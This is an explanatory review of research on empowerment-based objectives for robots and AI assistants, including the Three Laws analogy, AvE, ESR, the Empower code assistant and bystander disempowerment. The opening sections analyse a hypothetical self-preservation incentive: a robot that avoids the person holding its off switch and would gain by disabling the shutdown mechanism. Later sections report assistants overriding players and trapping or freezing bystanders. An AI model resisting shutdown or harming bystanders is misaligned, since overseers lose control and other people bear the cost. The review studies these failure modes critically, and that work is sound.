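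A simulation in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* shows how such a conflict could arise. A robot shares a room with a person, and a safety mechanism turns the robot off whenever the two are too close. The robot's empowerment is zero in this shutdown zone and reduced just outside it, because the person might step towards the robot. A robot that maximised its own empowerment would therefore keep away from the person. If it could predict where the person was going, it could stay closer on the side they were moving away from. Salge and Polani gave the robot no way to disable the mechanism, but by the same calculation, disabling it would raise the robot's empowerment near the person.

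Salge and Polani nevertheless consider self-preservation useful, because a broken robot can't help anyone and cutting a robot's power may be dangerous if it is doing something vital or has to act to prevent damage. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main mission, at least at this stage of their work.

Making the robot's own empowerment secondary limits how much of the task it will sacrifice, but does not remove its incentive to avoid interruption. If two routes are equally good for the task and one passes the person with the off switch, a robot that breaks ties by its own empowerment will take the route that avoids that person. To make the robot accept interruption reliably, the designer would have to reward it for doing so as part of the task. Salge and Polani's ordering also ranks people's safety below the mission, which seems hard to defend as a general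 rule.

Penalising the machine's own empowerment would reverse the incentive, but it might also make the machine less capable. Ellis and colleagues cite a study by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner in which the effective empowerment of language-model agents correlated highly with their performance on web tasks.

### Three channels between a person and a robot

Salge and Polani took their inspiration from the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov published in 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders, and the third to protect its own existence, with each law giving way to those before it. Because robots can't reliably interpret words such as "harm", Salge and Polani propose three channel capacities that capture some of the same intentions without language:

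| Quantity | Information flows from | to | Related law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | the person's actions | the person's sensors | First |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | the person's actions | the robot's sensors | Second |
| Robot empowerment | the robot's actions | the robot's sensors | Third |

In each case, the robot chooses only its own actions. To raise human empowerment, for example, it has to change the person's surroundings or stay out of the person's way.

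In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not harm the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. This peak is clear only when the person is near the beam. Human empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside the person and obstructs them. It is the same for all robot positions far from the person, so maximizing it gives a distant robot no incentive to return.

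Transfer empowerment from the person to the robot measures how much the person's actions can influence the robot. In the room with the shutdown mechanism, it is highest in a ring around the person, where they can stop the robot or leave it running by moving a little. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared variable is limited, so the robot cannot fully control its own position if the person does. They therefore prefer transfer from the person to the robot over the reverse, which could reward the robot for taking control away from the person.

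A robot can also raise transfer empowerment by responding consistently. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see the person, and transfer empowerment is high wherever there is a clear line of sight. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn to steer such a robot with gestures. But the formula does not require the response to be helpful, since a robot that always did the opposite of what the person wanted would be just as predictable.

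The simplest way to combine the three quantities is a weighted sum. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton used one for the computer-controlled companion in their dungeon game, although their transfer term ran from the companion to the player. Without that term, the companion would not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where the companion's own empowerment was low. In another scene, enemies threatened both characters. The companion first escaped its own death, then rescued the player and finally defended itself. The player had more health, so could survive some damage, and kept a useful ally. A strict ranking with the player's empowerment first might not have let the companion save itself first.

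The weights in such a sum are arbitrary, and Salge and Polani suggest that a longer horizon might make them unnecessary. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment far enough ahead would look after itself so that it could help later. It might accept giving one person a scratch to prevent the destruction of every robot on Earth, because people would otherwise lose the robots' future help. This is a conjecture, and it could bring back the original problem, because a robot that expects to give a person many options next year has a reason to resist being switched off by that person today, unless the calculation gives enough weight to the person's option to stop it.

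These simulations mostly show how the values vary with the robot's position in simple rooms. In a real building, a robot would also have to recognise people and know what each can do and perceive. The usual open-loop calculation can't fully account for two agents that react to each other.

### A person's empowerment as a bonus

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), added a person's empowerment directly to a machine's reward and tested the method with real people. The machine maximises the discounted sum of

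R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E_human(s_h),

where s_a is the machine's state and s_h the person's. R_original covers whatever the machine should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. This is a weighted bonus with α = 1 and β = c_emp.

The method is meant for cases where the machine does not know what the person wants. The usual alternative is to infer the goal from the person's actions, which can fail if the list of possible goals is wrong or very long. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and an assistant could move the blocks. They ran 100 trials per starting position, with random goals. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

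| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |

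Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further information about the goal, and neither made any progress. An empowerment-maximising assistant would move the block because it restricts the person's movement whatever their goal is. But the person took longer to reach the goal with this assistant than with one that inferred goals from the right candidate goals, so empowerment is mainly useful when the goal is hard to infer.

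The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A program acted as copilot and could override the player's inputs. Its reward depended on landing at the correct site, but it could not see where the site was and had to rely on the player's last 20 inputs.

Calculating empowerment during the game would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated 10 random action sequences from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions as the bonus. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and chose c_emp = 0.001. In tests with simulated pilots, the bonus raised the landing rate from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that often pressed the wrong button. It made little difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it).

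Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each of two copilots, one trained with the bonus and one without. They were not told how the copilots differed, and the order varied between participants. The average landing rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it, a statistically significant difference. Participants agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also rated their own control higher with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

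The copilot with the bonus helped mainly by slowing and steadying the lander. Participants said this left them with less control over the left and right thrusters, although most could work with it. When c_emp was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered without ever landing. The agent that stays in the hub to collect its bonus fails in the same way, but here the bonus was supposed to measure the human's control.

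The measure may partly explain this. The player and the copilot control the same lander, so a steady hover can score well even if the player's inputs have little effect. Variance also doesn't distinguish control from chance, so random gusts of wind would raise the variance but lower true empowerment. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes the noise is the same in every state. The study is good evidence that a bonus for controllability can help people with a difficult task, but it doesn't directly test a bonus for the player's own empowerment.

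### When empowering a person raises their reward

Du and colleagues' experiments do not explain why a person with more empowerment should get more of what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove a link under certain assumptions. They use effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves:

E_eff = E[Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | hₜ)].

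Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, hₜ is the history up to that point, and s⁺ is a state at a random later time. The assistant influences E_eff by changing which states the person reaches and how much their actions matter there. The theorem is

√E_eff ≤ (κ/e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/κ) √E_eff,

where e is about 2.718 and J is the person's expected discounted reward, averaged over all the rewards they might have and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number κ describes how consistently the person chooses better actions. The theorem has four assumptions:

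1. **The person is Boltzmann-rational.** They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(κQ), where Q is the reward they can expect after it. If κ = 10 and one of two actions is better by 0.1, they choose it about 73% of the time.
2. **No state is favoured in advance.** The person's reward comes from a distribution that treats all states alike.
3. **Every state is reachable.** Some combination of human and machine behaviour gives each state a positive probability.
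4. **The horizon is long.** The discount γ has to be sufficiently close to 1.

Over a long enough horizon, the starting position and any single action have little direct effect on where the person ends up. The person's current action then helps predict the distant future mainly because it reveals their goal. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions can reveal much about the goal only if pursuing it earns noticeably more than acting at random. High effective empowerment therefore implies a minimum average reward.

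Suppose κ = 10 and the assistant raises effective empowerment from 0.25 to 1 nat. The lower bound on the average reward rises from 0.14 to 0.27, but the actual average could still fall, for example from 0.5 to 0.3.

The theorem also gives no guarantee for any particular reward. Suppose a person could have any of ten goals, and an assistant makes nine of them easier and the tenth impossible. The average may improve, but a person with the tenth goal is worse off. In an example from Myers and colleagues, a family that decides to have a child will have fewer choices of holiday destination, but an assistant should not try to prevent the decision. The theorem as stated does not apply if some goals are more likely than others, and Myers and colleagues say it would need a correction term.

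Their practical method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains networks to predict later states with and without knowledge of the person's action. The assistant gets a higher reward when knowing the action makes the later state easier to predict, and it has no separate task reward. Myers and colleagues normally used a discount of 0.9. The theorem requires a discount close enough to 1 but gives no threshold, so support for the method has to come from the experiments alone.

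With two blocks in Du and colleagues' grid, ESR learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did as well. With more blocks, ESR did better and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the methods in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, ESR scored 91, compared with 69 for random actions, 39 for a method that infers the partner's reward, and 5 for AvE.

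The ESR assistant learned to follow its partner's lead. In one kitchen, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner, but helping with the first gave the partner's choice more effect. Myers and colleagues did not test ESR with real people, who may behave differently from the simulated partner.

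### A language model that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code while a person types. Such assistants often make a wrong assumption in a long passage of code, which the programmer then has to find and correct. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would complete the obvious parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

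Their method, Empower, starts with finished programs. It cuts each program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation that satisfies

−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

where a token is a short piece of text, π̂ is the language model's estimated probability, and η is a threshold that the designer chooses. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability above 0.80. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The first two together have a probability of 0.86, and all three have 0.43. The assistant therefore learns to suggest two tokens and leave the third to the programmer.

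The mutual information between a person's next token and the later text cannot exceed the uncertainty about that token. Predictable text therefore gives the person little effective empowerment, and they lose little if the assistant writes it. Unpredictable text doesn't necessarily give them much empowerment either. An arbitrary variable name, for example, is hard to predict but may have almost no effect on the rest of the program. The rule identifies some text that is not worth a person's time, but it doesn't measure how much control they gain by writing the rest.

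Ellis and colleagues trained three assistants, each with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Empower is designed for text written by people, but another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote these solutions, and some were wrong. Gemma then played the human programmer on 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting suggestions and adding its own code. Ellis and colleagues report that it solved 192% more problems on average with Empower than with an assistant fine-tuned on ordinary continuations. The assistants were trained on output from the model they were helping, which may have made its code easier to predict. However, when a different model played the programmer, it also solved more problems with Empower than with the alternatives.

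In a study with 18 people, each participant worked on a Python problem, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a model trained with Empower at η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16. The other was the same model without Empower training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

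| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions are statistically significant. Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but it made so many fewer suggestions that participants accepted only about 17 of them, compared with about 21 from the untrained model. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain some of the difference in deletions. The study therefore shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted less, but not whether the threshold rule works better than another way of making suggestions shorter and less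 frequent.

Empower replaces the task reward rather than adding to it. The assistant receives no reward for passing tests, and Ellis and colleagues did not remove failed solutions from the training data. Their results suggest that a simple stand-in for human empowerment can help train a language model, but don't show how to balance it against a reward for correct code. Ellis and colleagues also tested only competitive programming problems, where the code may differ considerably from ordinary software.

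### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that raises one person's empowerment may lower someone else's. For example, an assistant that keeps a manager's calendar flexible by reserving meeting rooms leaves fewer rooms for everybody else. Yang and colleagues call the other people bystanders and measure the harm as

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where J_B is the bystander's discounted sum of effective empowerment over an episode. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is positive. Yang and colleagues also prove that this happens whenever the losses from actions that help the user but harm the bystander outweigh any gains the bystander gets elsewhere. This follows almost directly from the definition, so how often it happens has to come from experiments.

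Yang and colleagues simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5 × 5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities and counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than it did with an assistant that acted at random.

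| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Bystanders lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment. A higher figure, 96%, came from inferring the user's goal instead, so the problem is not specific to empowerment. The difference between the two objectives was statistically significant only for the two assistants that could move any box.

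Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, which reduces the incentive to freeze them. If this explanation is right, the bystander was safer because of this assumption, and a more accurate model of the bystander might remove the protection.

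The assistants disempowered the bystander in several ways. Some built a bottleneck out of boxes and stood in it. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box that the assistant never moved. The measure counts this failure to help as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander, although the bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

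The percentages also do not show how much empowerment the bystanders lost, because the definition counts any decrease. Yang and colleagues estimated empowerment by looking three steps ahead and assuming that all the other agents moved at random. The estimate therefore reflects an assistant's interference only through the positions and restrictions the assistant has already produced.

One remedy is to include the bystander in the objective by having the assistant maximise J_U + λJ_B, where J_U is the same sum for the user. Yang and colleagues tried λ = 1 in 110 layouts where each person had to collect a key before entering a goal. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned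 significantly less.

Yang and colleagues see no objectively correct value for λ, because choosing one means deciding whose control matters more. Myers and colleagues raise a similar concern about who should be empowered, and point out that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a machine that minimises a chosen person's empowerment. Adding more bystanders to the sum requires the assistant to know what each of them can do, which may be unrealistic in a space many people share.
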